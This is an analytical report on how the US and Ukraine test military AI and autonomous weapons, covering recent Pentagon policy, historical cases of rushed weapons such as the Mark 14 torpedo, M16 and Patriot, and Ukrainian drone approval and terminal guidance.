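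But duplication can be useful. If two independent reviewers each miss 20 percent of serious faults, together they miss only 4 percent (0.20 × 0.20), so removing one lets through five times as many. The benefit is smaller if both rely on the same data and make the same mistakes. An outside reviewer is most valuable when the service running the test also wants to buy the weapon. Removing the duplication may also save little time, since GAO found in 2015 that the office's oversight had added little to the cost and length of weapons programs.

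The order to cut the office came nine months before the Iran war, so that war cannot have caused it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza were already under way and may have made speed seem more important, but the order aimed to reduce redundancy and staff. Congress created the middle tier a decade earlier, also when the United States was not fighting a major war. War is therefore not the sole cause of weaker testing, and a domestic effort to shrink the bureaucracy explains the order more directly.

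### The January 2026 AI strategy

The AI strategy also predates the Iran war, but it told officials to act as if they were already at war. The Department of War ranked slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" and required staff to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also made companies' ability to support this schedule a primary criterion for buying models.

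The case for the deadline is that models improve quickly, and an old model can have faults that a newer one does not. Thirty days may also be enough to run an automated set of questions, especially if a company provides the model before its public release, but it is very little time for a realistic trial with the analysts and officers who will use the model. A new model can do better on average and still fail at a task its predecessor handled well, so each important use needs its own check.

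The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. It cannot waive the statutory requirement for operational testing of major programs, but much of the testing for smaller programs and AI software depends on department policy. Directive 3000.09 is also a policy, with its own waiver procedure, and the strategy does not make clear whether the board could bypass that procedure. If it did, lawyers might disagree about whether the Pentagon had to notify Congress, because the new law applies to waivers "under" the directive.

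Some of the strategy's projects leave little room for conventional testing. One, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years". Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Each of the strategy's seven leading projects had to give users a first demonstration within six months. The strategy also funds systems mainly according to how much people use them and how they affect missions. A popular system that makes rare but serious mistakes could do well by these measures.

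The Pentagon has continued to push for speed. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a memo in November to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons may already be exempt from the senior review because their targets are equipment and they often defend bases.

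### What NSPM-11 orders

On 5 June 2026, after the Iran war had begun, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced one from the Biden administration. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), this shifted the priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) only partly supports the idea that U.S. rules allow agencies to deploy AI first and test it later. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced frontier models available without delay. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing processes so they could adopt new models faster.

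The same memorandum requires "rigorous" testing and evaluation. It gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. A plan for new computing facilities was to include an AI test range, where agencies could try systems on national-security tasks. Agencies must also prioritize research on reliability, control and robustness. The memorandum defines robustness to include performance outside the conditions a system was built for.

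The orders for speed are more immediate than the orders for testing. The test range depends on available funding, and White House officials had to review the testing methods before any publication. Because the new purchasing processes and the testing methods had the same deadline, agencies could speed up purchasing before they had agreed tests to apply. The memorandum also does not require systems to pass those tests before deployment.

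Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a company from quietly replacing a tested model with an untested one, but a company that discovered a dangerous fault might also be unable to switch the model off.

Advocacy groups disagreed about the memorandum. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed its "meaningful steps" (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). The privacy organization EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum removed guardrails and paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption and reliable systems as parts of the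 same policy. Whether the two goals are compatible will depend largely on the testing methods and on whether agencies wait for the results.

The memorandum cites outdated bureaucracy and foreign competitors as reasons for speed and does not mention Iran. The war may still have influenced it, but the strategy issued before the fighting began gives the same reasons.

### Has the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09?

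NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. As of 2 December, the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest one public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. Whether a revision would widen or tighten the exemptions is unknown.

The memorandum gives few details about what the update must contain, except that it must respect the chain of command and fit the broader policy of faster adoption with assured reliability. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they would also give officials a regular opportunity to loosen the rules gradually.

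Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks. In a letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing attacks on American troops. He also warned that an accident could lead another country to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy might then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had rushed into use.

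Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. Even a small change could exempt many weapons from the senior review they now need. If the Pentagon allowed an operator to select "all tanks of this model" as a specific target group, for example, many of these weapons would count as semi-autonomous. A Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

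### Who checks the AI that is not a weapon?

For AI outside Directive 3000.09, from image analysis to office software, the Pentagon relies heavily on a policy it calls Responsible AI. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). A 2022 plan set out 64 groups of tasks for putting the policy into practice. As of April 2026, 29 were incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news report on GAO's findings.

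The policy's basic principles are guidelines in a memo. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The effect of the principles therefore depends on people who can explain them and persuade project teams to follow them. The Pentagon authorized ten positions for this work in 2023, but only three had staff in February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest.

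GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Officials for six projects had identified risks in using them in an operational environment, which is not necessarily a bad sign, since a careful team should find risks. More worryingly, officials for four projects said the requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI principles, and officials for three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. However, some projects were at an early stage, and GAO cautioned that ten examples cannot represent the whole department.

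According to Bot Mutiny, nine of the ten organizations had established bodies to supervise their AI or taken steps to do so. But the Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and the Air Force had trouble seeing how companies' proprietary models worked or what data they used.

The council that coordinates this work stopped meeting in late 2024, under the previous administration, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, staff in four parts of the department ran into problems that they said they could have solved more easily together. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter with a meeting schedule and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October 2026, according to NPR.

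## What happened when earlier wars rushed technology into use?

Long before AI, armed forces sent equipment to war without knowing how it would fail. The Mark 14 torpedo, the M16 rifle and the Patriot missile all had faults that different tests could have revealed. DDT and penicillin, also rushed into wartime use, went on sale to civilians in 1945 under very different rules.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

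The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo on American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War. Its magnetic exploder was meant to sense a ship's hull and set off the warhead beneath the keel. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. Each one cost about $160,000 in today's money, and factories could not make enough of them. The navy instead used exercise torpedoes that had a camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and counted a run as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship.

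The navy live-tested an early version of the exploder in 1926 by firing two torpedoes at an old submarine. One blew the submarine in two and the other passed beneath it without exploding, according to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, a page on a hobbyist history site. One failure in two shots fits a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent, so the test proved little except that the exploder could work.

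In combat, submarine crews discovered three serious faults in their torpedoes, each of which had hidden the next. The torpedoes ran about 10 feet (3 metres) too deep, which the Naval Undersea Museum attributes to warheads that were heavier than the exercise heads. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood proved this fault in mid-1942 by having submarines fire into nets. Once crews set their torpedoes to run shallower, many exploded too early. In April 1943 the submarine Tunney fired ten at three Japanese aircraft carriers, and seven that would have hit exploded before reaching them. The Pacific Fleet switched off the magnetic exploders that June and relied on the contact exploder, which was meant to fire on impact. But a direct hit bent its firing pin, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to be duds.

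The navy fixed the Mark 14 torpedo's contact exploder in September 1943, 21 months after the United States entered the war, according to the reference site NavWeaps. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, had at first blamed the submarine captains, and some of them lost their commands. A passage quoted by Zimmerman (2013) credits crews in the field with finding and fixing every major defect over the bureau's opposition. By early 1944 the Mark 14 was very reliable, though the navy never completely eliminated its tendency to run in circles.

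Skipping the live tests wasted more money than it saved. By the time of the net trials, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, worth about $130 million at today's price, with little result. Thirty live shots before the war would have cost less than $5 million, and the first few would probably have revealed faults this common.

The lack of realistic tests also led to bad tactics. The navy told its torpedo bomber pilots to fly low and slowly so that a related torpedo, the Mark 13, would survive hitting the water. This made the aircraft easy targets, and at the Battle of Midway the Japanese shot down nearly all of them. Later tests showed that low, slow drops damaged the torpedo more because it hit the water at a flat angle.

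Japan's navy, by contrast, tested its torpedoes extensively against target ships in peacetime. Cox credits those tests for the reliability of the navy's Type 93, which took from the early 1920s until 1935 to develop. If anything, the American failure left people too cautious, rather than with a lasting habit of skipping tests. NavWeaps reports that magnetic exploders still aroused distrust 30 years after the war.

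### The M16 rifle

The U.S. Army first bought the M16 rifle in 1963, in limited numbers, as a special-purpose weapon. The Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) acknowledges that by 1965 the demand for firepower in Vietnam had left too little time to test the rifle thoroughly.

The rifle still went through about 250 tests. Only two took place in tropical conditions, even though troops had used it in combat only in the tropics. Some samples were also tiny. In one series, four of the nine environmental trials used only two rifles each, including one that often failed to eject its cartridges.

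The most damaging omission was in the tests of a new propellant, the powder that drives the bullet. Du Pont, which made the original powder, said it could not meet the Army's limits on pressure and velocity. The Army tested alternatives in March and April 1964, then approved a "ball" powder made by Olin Mathieson. The testers did not measure the cyclic rate, how fast the rifle fires on automatic. With the new powder, the rate could approach 960 rounds a minute, above the specified limit of 850, and the rifle malfunctioned more often. A representative of Colt, the rifle's manufacturer, warned an Army-led committee about the cyclic rate on 24–25 March, while the tests were under way.

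In later trials, the standard rifle had 11.15 stoppages per 1,000 rounds, while a nearly identical Colt rifle with a heavier buffer, the part that absorbs the recoil, had 3.02. If stoppages happen at random, a soldier with the standard rifle had about a 20 percent chance of at least one in each 20-round magazine. The heavier buffer would have cut that to 6 percent.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967), from an inquiry led by Representative Richard Ichord, found that ball powder was the major contributor to the rifle's malfunctions and that test data did not justify the switch to it. The U.S. Army conceded that adequate tests would have revealed the problem with the cyclic rate. But it disputed that the powder had caused the most serious malfunction, a failure to extract the spent cartridge, and blamed poor cleaning, worn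 parts and corroded chambers. The Army was partly responsible for the poor cleaning. Its rifle project office had asked for a chamber brush in June 1963, but the Army did not award a contract for one until May 1966.

The inquiry also found that officials had knowingly accepted rifles that would not pass the approved test. Colt had told the Army that more than half would fail on cyclic rate if it had to test them with both powders. The Army let Colt use only the Du Pont type in the factory test, even though about 90 percent of the rounds that troops used in Vietnam up to September 1966 contained ball powder. The Army accepted the finding about the rifles, but rejected the charge that its failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

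The heavier buffer went into production in December 1966, two and a half years after the Army approved the powder, and a chrome-plated chamber followed in September 1967. The Army took a shortcut with the repair too, finishing its most thorough test of the buffer only in January 1968, more than a year after production began. An independent test in Panama confirmed that the changes helped, though.

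Time's *Powder Pains* reported that the Pentagon had ordered modifications to all the services' rifles, including about 135,000 in Vietnam, but judged the jamming less severe than some critics claimed. The Army also argued that the early M16s gave its units the firepower to repel attacks. That may justify sending the rifle to Vietnam early, but it does not excuse testing the powder without measuring the cyclic rate. The testers were already firing the ammunition, so measuring it would probably have added very little time.

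After the inquiry, the Army strengthened its test regulations and began requiring a coordinated test plan for new equipment, so the scandal led to more testing, at least on paper.

### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

The Army originally designed the Patriot air-defence system to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, and expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews kept it running for days in fixed positions to defend against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles it had never faced before. On 25 February a Scud hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area had been running for over 100 hours and did not fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error.

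The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth never ends when written in binary, just as one third never ends in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits in which to store numbers. It therefore used about 0.0999999046 instead of 0.1. The difference is tiny, but it accumulated with every tick of the clock. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million ticks:

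3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

To follow a Scud, the system used the missile's speed and the time to predict where it would appear next. It then processed only signals from a small area around that point, called the range gate. An error in time shifted the gate by the error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO calculated the effect:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
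|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The shift after 100 hours would still be about 575 metres at the lower speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour. The system could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours.

Two weeks before the attack, the Army had the information it needed to predict the failure. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had refused to do because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate, it would shift by 50 percent after 20 hours, and tracking would fail. Army officials did not calculate this because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for so long.

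Officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

Writing and releasing the correction had taken five days, and delivering it took another ten. Even without the correction, an instruction to restart the computer every few hours would have kept the range gate in place, because restarting reset the clock to zero. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long use.

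### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When the Army first fielded the Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a human stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* that Scuds in the Gulf War arrived too fast for the slower mode, so crews switched to automatic. After the war, the Army was confident in the system and kept using it in automatic mode.

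The Army had little evidence for its confidence in the Patriot missile. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed its target in only about 9 percent of cases. The true success rate may have been higher, but the Army had not collected the data needed to determine it.

Hawley warned about overreliance on automatic mode in 1992. Operational tests after the war produced some of the same kinds of mistakes that later killed aircrew. The Army did not act on the warning or the test results, and it cut the training and experience of its crews. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the operators' other skills atrophy.

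On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the classification criteria covered such missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's identification system had also failed without its crew knowing, and some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight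 path changed.

Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. This precaution contributed to another accident. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

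The Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust its software. The Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that this approach suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 Iraq war, in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board still considered the missile defence a substantial success, because eight of the nine engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did.

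The Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and the Army added practice with false alarms and checks on firing decisions. But in 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests. Of these cases, the Patriot's is the closest to normalization, because a practice the Army had once advised against became routine after it seemed to work in a war.

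### DDT and penicillin

During the Second World War, American government scientists tested the insecticide DDT as a powder against lice, which carry typhus. They studied whether it worked and whether brief exposure poisoned people, but had little time to learn what years of exposure would do or how spraying whole fields would affect birds and fish. In the winter of 1943–44, Allied teams in Naples used louse powders, including DDT, on more than a million people during a typhus epidemic, which soon subsided.

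Using DDT against typhus was probably the right decision, since the disease was an immediate danger and the exposure was short. But by October 1945 Americans could buy it for their homes and farms, and the law did not require manufacturers to prove that these new uses were safe. A 1947 law required companies to register pesticides, but until 1964 they could insist on registration even if the government objected. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* drew wide attention to the damage in 1962. The United States banned nearly all uses in 1972, 27 years after civilian sales began, though some countries still use DDT against malaria.

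Penicillin reached civilians quickly too, but doctors kept collecting evidence as its use grew. The drug was scarce at first, so the US government put a committee led by the physician Chester Keefer in charge of the civilian supply. The committee gave penicillin to selected doctors on condition that they report their results, and in 1943 it published an account of 500 patients. The doctors did not randomly assign patients to a comparison group, as they would in a modern trial. But penicillin cured infections that had usually been fatal, so doctors could see that it worked without a comparison group.

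The government saved time by having companies build factories while clinical studies continued. If penicillin had failed, the government would have wasted money, but doctors would not already have given millions of people an ineffective drug. Pharmacies began general sales in March 1945, and that July Congress required the government to test and certify penicillin products. The studies did not prevent every problem, and hospitals were seeing resistant bacteria within a few years.

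Because penicillin was scarce, the penicillin committee could require doctors who wanted it to supply data. DDT was cheap and plentiful, so no one had similar power over its users. Since 1938, American manufacturers had also needed to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but no such rule covered insecticides.

### The limits of these comparisons

Five hand-picked cases cannot show how often rushed technology fails. People remember the M16 because it jammed, and few write histories of a radio that was rushed into use and worked. If armies rushed 200 devices into use and ten failed badly, the rate of bad failures would be 5 percent, but someone who had read only about those ten would think rushed devices nearly always fail. Other examples, such as the drugs and vaccines that American troops received for the 1991 Gulf War, might also give a different impression.

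The Mark 14 torpedo is weak evidence that war causes poor testing, because the US Navy skipped live tests in peacetime and ran them only after entering the war. Comparing it with Japan's torpedoes does not isolate the effect of war either, because both navies developed their torpedoes in peacetime.

The cases are more useful for showing how faults escape testing. The number of tests mattered less than whether they included the conditions that caused the failure: a full-weight warhead, the new powder's effect on the cyclic rate, or a computer left running for days. Another 250 tests of the M16 in a temperate climate might have missed the same problems.

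AI systems may be harder to diagnose than these weapons. The torpedo's firing pin bent so reliably on direct hits that the navy could confirm the fault by firing at a cliff, but a crew may never be able to reproduce a target recognizer's rare mistakes. Although engineers can correct software much faster than they can replace rifle parts, the finished correction still reached Dhahran too late.

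## How are autonomous drones tested in the war in Ukraine?

Ukraine can approve a new drone for its armed forces in about ten days, based largely on tests that the manufacturer designs and runs. Much of the remaining testing happens at the front, where crews use the drone against Russian forces and report problems to the manufacturer. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) reports that the war has cut development cycles from years to weeks or even days.

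People often call these drones autonomous, but most of them have terminal guidance at most, so a pilot still chooses the target.

### From the workshop to approval

A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera. A small Ukrainian company that builds one with terminal guidance can ask for help from Brave1, a government-backed programme that connects developers with soldiers, investors and officials. United24 Media's *Inside Brave1, the tech hub powering Ukraine's battlefield innovations* lists help with testing and grants of 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (about $12,000 to $200,000).

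The company then applies for codification, in which the Ministry of Defence gives a product a NATO stock code and authorizes its supply to the armed forces. According to the ministry's *Codification of military equipment samples*, the company writes a test programme, runs the tests and submits a report confirming each performance figure it has declared. A military representative checks the design documents, and a ministry commission compares the test results with the declared figures. If the company declares the drone's range and payload but not how often its targeting lock jumps to the wrong object, the commission may have no test results on those errors to check.

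Before October 2023, approval took months. The process included a study of the paperwork, several tests and research into whether the armed forces needed the product, according to Ukrinform's *Gov't endorses motion to speed up delivery of drones, e-warfare capabilities*. The government then let its agencies buy drones after completing joint tests with the manufacturers. Mind's *It started working* reported that the first approvals under the new scheme took a few days. By then, manufacturers had submitted 354 weapons and other items, of which the ministry had approved 108 and was still studying 199.

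Ukraine's Ministry of Defence now promises a decision within ten days of receiving complete documents, according to its *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. The ten days exclude the manufacturer's own tests, whereas the months the process used to take included some testing, so comparing the two figures overstates the time saved.

The government has changed the rules repeatedly:

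| Date | Legal act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Resolution 159 | Sets the standard procedure for weapons trials |
| November 2022 | Resolution 1275 | Sets wartime rules for buying weapons |
| March 2023 | Resolution 256 | Starts a pilot project for buying Ukrainian drones |
| October 2023 | Government resolution | Lets agencies buy drones after joint tests |
| December 2024 | Resolution 1450 | Updates the approval steps for tactical drones |
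| March 2026 | Amendments to several resolutions | Drops proof of urgent need and, for tactical drones, standard state quality checks |
| April 2026 | Government resolution | Lets the ministry buy new products for combat testing |
| June 2026 | Resolution 829 | Exempts two international testing schemes from Resolution 159 |

Under the March 2026 changes, the manufacturer of a tactical drone issues its own quality certificate and takes full responsibility for the drone's safety and declared performance, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a summary by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko. That gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful, but an attack drone destroys itself on impact, so the army may find it hard to prove that the software was at fault.

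Some drones reach troops without codification. According to the Defence Procurement Agency, manufacturers of uncodified drones can also join the state programmes that supply military units if they submit the required documents and sign a contract.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence codified 1,526 models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, up from 983 in the same period of 2025, according to its *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026). At that pace, about six a day, officials probably have to rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them.

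### Trials with frontline units

The April 2026 resolution added a test for new products, which had often reached the front untested. They had been arriving in combat units in an "uncontrolled" way because no proper legal procedure existed, according to *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026), a statement from Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP. The defense ministry can now buy a new product quickly and give it to units for combat testing. The units decide whether it works, and only products that prove effective can join the regular supply list.

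NACP found that the draft resolution did not specify the grounds for buying a product, so an official could have favoured a friend's company. The ministry corrected this before the government adopted the resolution.

Frontline units have good reason to reject a drone that does not work, and they are independent of the company selling it. But under the resolution, their task is to judge effectiveness, which is only part of what a safety test would measure. Their trials may also be too short to detect some faults. A unit that tries 20 drones and sees no false locks cannot rule out a false-lock rate of almost 14 percent with 95 percent confidence.

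Ukraine can partly make up for small trials by combining records from many units. It has introduced Mission Control software across all its corps, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine deploys unified drone command system in just two months*. The software records drone operations and gives commanders an overview of how effective those operations are. In principle, analysts could use these records to compare thousands of flights by different models. But the results would depend on what crews enter, and a crew whose drone misses may not know whether the cause was jamming, a poor lock or a faulty motor.

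Manufacturers use complaints from the front to update their drones. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a manufacturer must run a "type test" if a change improves a production drone's performance or alters its operating conditions. The manufacturer agrees the test programme with a military representative and can run the test at its own site. An update that doubles the distance at which a drone can lock on to a target would seem to need such a test.

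Ruzic describes software developers who work close to combat units and send out updates during the fighting. It is unclear how often developers stop to run a safety evaluation before they release an update. Five hundred strikes with one version of the software provide little evidence about how a new version that tracks targets differently will perform. It is also unclear whether combat feedback can count as testing at all.

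### How terminal guidance works

A typical attack with terminal guidance has five steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone toward the target by radio while watching its video.
2. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and the software stores the pattern of pixels around the mark.
3. In each new video frame, the software looks for the closest match to that pattern. It keeps updating the pattern because the target looks larger as the drone approaches.
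4. The software measures how far the target is from the centre of the picture and adjusts the motors to reduce the difference.
5. If the radio link fails, the drone continues toward the target without the pilot.

Updating the pattern can cause errors. If smoke or a tree partly covers a truck, the software may add some of the background to its pattern and start following the background instead. Some programs also recognize types of object, such as tanks. This can help a drone find its target again after losing sight of it, but the drone might then pick a similar vehicle nearby.

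Radio links often fail during the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight to its target, because Russian forces place jammers near valuable targets and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. The pilot therefore tends to lose control when accurate steering matters most. Terminal guidance lets the drone steer itself to the target after the link fails.

Jamming is a strong reason to change how drones work, and fibre-optic cable is an alternative to AI targeting. The drone unrolls a thin cable that carries the video and commands, and a jammer cannot affect it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine use fibre-optic cable. The cable limits where the drone can fly, but the pilot stays in control until impact and the army has no targeting software to test.

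The software's lock-on distance matters for safety. Early systems took over for the last few hundred metres, while some newer ones can lock on from about 2,000 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 400 metres in 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72 seconds. During those 72 seconds, a civilian car could drive up to the target, and a pilot who had lost the radio link could not call off the attack.

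Laboratory results can also make the software look better than it is. A small drone cannot carry a powerful computer, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. A drone may also have to tell a working tank from a destroyed one, which a standard set of labelled pictures may not test.

### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

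AI-guided drones can often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, according to Kateryna Bondar, an analyst and former adviser to the Ukrainian government (Breaking Defense, *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, 2025). If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an army needs 1/*p* drones per success on average, so these figures imply a success rate of 50 to 100 percent with AI guidance and 11 to 13 percent without it. This is roughly consistent with the often-quoted rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

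These figures are estimates from the battlefield, not from experiments that randomly gave some crews terminal guidance and others ordinary drones. Commanders may give the best equipment to their best pilots or use it against easier targets, and either would make the software seem more effective than it is.

Jamming also affects how to interpret comparisons between human pilots and terminal guidance software. Suppose a pilot's radio link survives the final approach 20 percent of the time, and a pilot with a working link hits the target 60 percent of the time. The pilot's overall hit rate is then 0.20 × 0.60 = 12 percent. Software that hits 70 percent of the time with or without a link would make the drone almost six times as effective. At a test range without jamming, the same software would raise the hit rate only from 60 to 70 percent. A peacetime test could therefore miss most of the benefit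 of terminal guidance, just as it could miss a fault.

A hit rate also depends on which flights it includes. If a unit launches 100 drones, of which 40 fail or crash before they can lock on and 45 hit their targets, the hit rate is 45 percent of launches but 75 percent of locks, and a manufacturer would prefer to advertise the second figure.

There is little good evidence of how well autonomous drones perform in Ukraine. The Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, according to Ruzic. Russian analysts who examined captured Bumblebees praised their components. Both facts suggest a serious weapon, but neither shows how often it hits its target. Reports of a direct-hit rate above 70 percent don't explain how crews counted misses, so the figure is hard to interpret.

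Even a reliable hit rate would not measure safety, which also depends on how often terminal guidance locks onto the wrong object, hits friendly troops or harms civilians. There appear to be no systematic public figures for any of these. United Nations monitors count civilians killed or injured by short-range drones, but their figures do not separate attacks steered by pilots from those steered by software. Armies have a legitimate reason to keep detailed failure rates secret, since an enemy could use them to choose countermeasures.

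The missing figures matter because both sides use so many drones. CSIS reports that Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands a month. As a hypothetical example, if 20,000 of those had terminal guidance and one in 500 struck the wrong object, there would be 40 such strikes a month. A fault too rare for any one crew to notice could therefore still cause regular harm.

### What humans still decide

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukraine's drones as partly autonomous and says human oversight is still critical in decisions to attack. A typical first-person-view (FPV) drone strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who authorizes the attack.

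Defence against long-range drones is more automated. Russia launches large numbers of Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones at Ukrainian cities. According to Online.UA's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already capable of autonomously shooting down Russian fighters*, Brave1 has developed technology that automates 95 percent of the process of intercepting them. The operator still makes the most important decision, selecting the target and ordering its destruction, and the system then guides the interceptor to it. Mistakes are less likely to kill someone than in a ground attack because a Shahed has nobody aboard, but the interceptor could hit a friendly aircraft or drop debris on people below.

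Ukrainian forces have also used small groups of drones that coordinate their own attacks. A 2025 Wall Street Journal report, linked by Steckler, describes drones using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. A typical group had one drone to observe and two to drop small bombs. People set the target area and approved the attack, and the drones determined when each would strike. Under the Pentagon's definition, such a group would be an autonomous weapon if people approved an attack on anything hostile in a square kilometre of forest, but not if they approved an attack on a particular trench.

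In 2023 the developers of Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, said that it had carried out some attacks without human oversight. But in 2025 Bondar said that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Both statements could be true if the Saker attacks were isolated trials, or they could reflect different ideas of what a killer robot is. Video of a strike rarely shows whether a person or a program picked the target.

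### Russia's Lancet and V2U

The Lancet is Russia's best-documented AI-equipped drone. Ruzic reports that open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024. Such counts show that Russia used the weapon widely, but they depend on published footage and probably leave out many misses, so they cannot confirm Russia's claimed hit rate of 77.7 percent.

Lancets have contained Jetson modules, small computers from the American company Nvidia that can analyse video aboard a drone. The modules show that the Lancet can run AI software, but not how autonomous it is. Ruzic writes that the drone's software selects targets without meaningful human review. But he also describes a January 2026 strike on an anti-aircraft gun in which a reconnaissance drone had already transmitted the target's coordinates, so the Lancet did not have to find the target itself.

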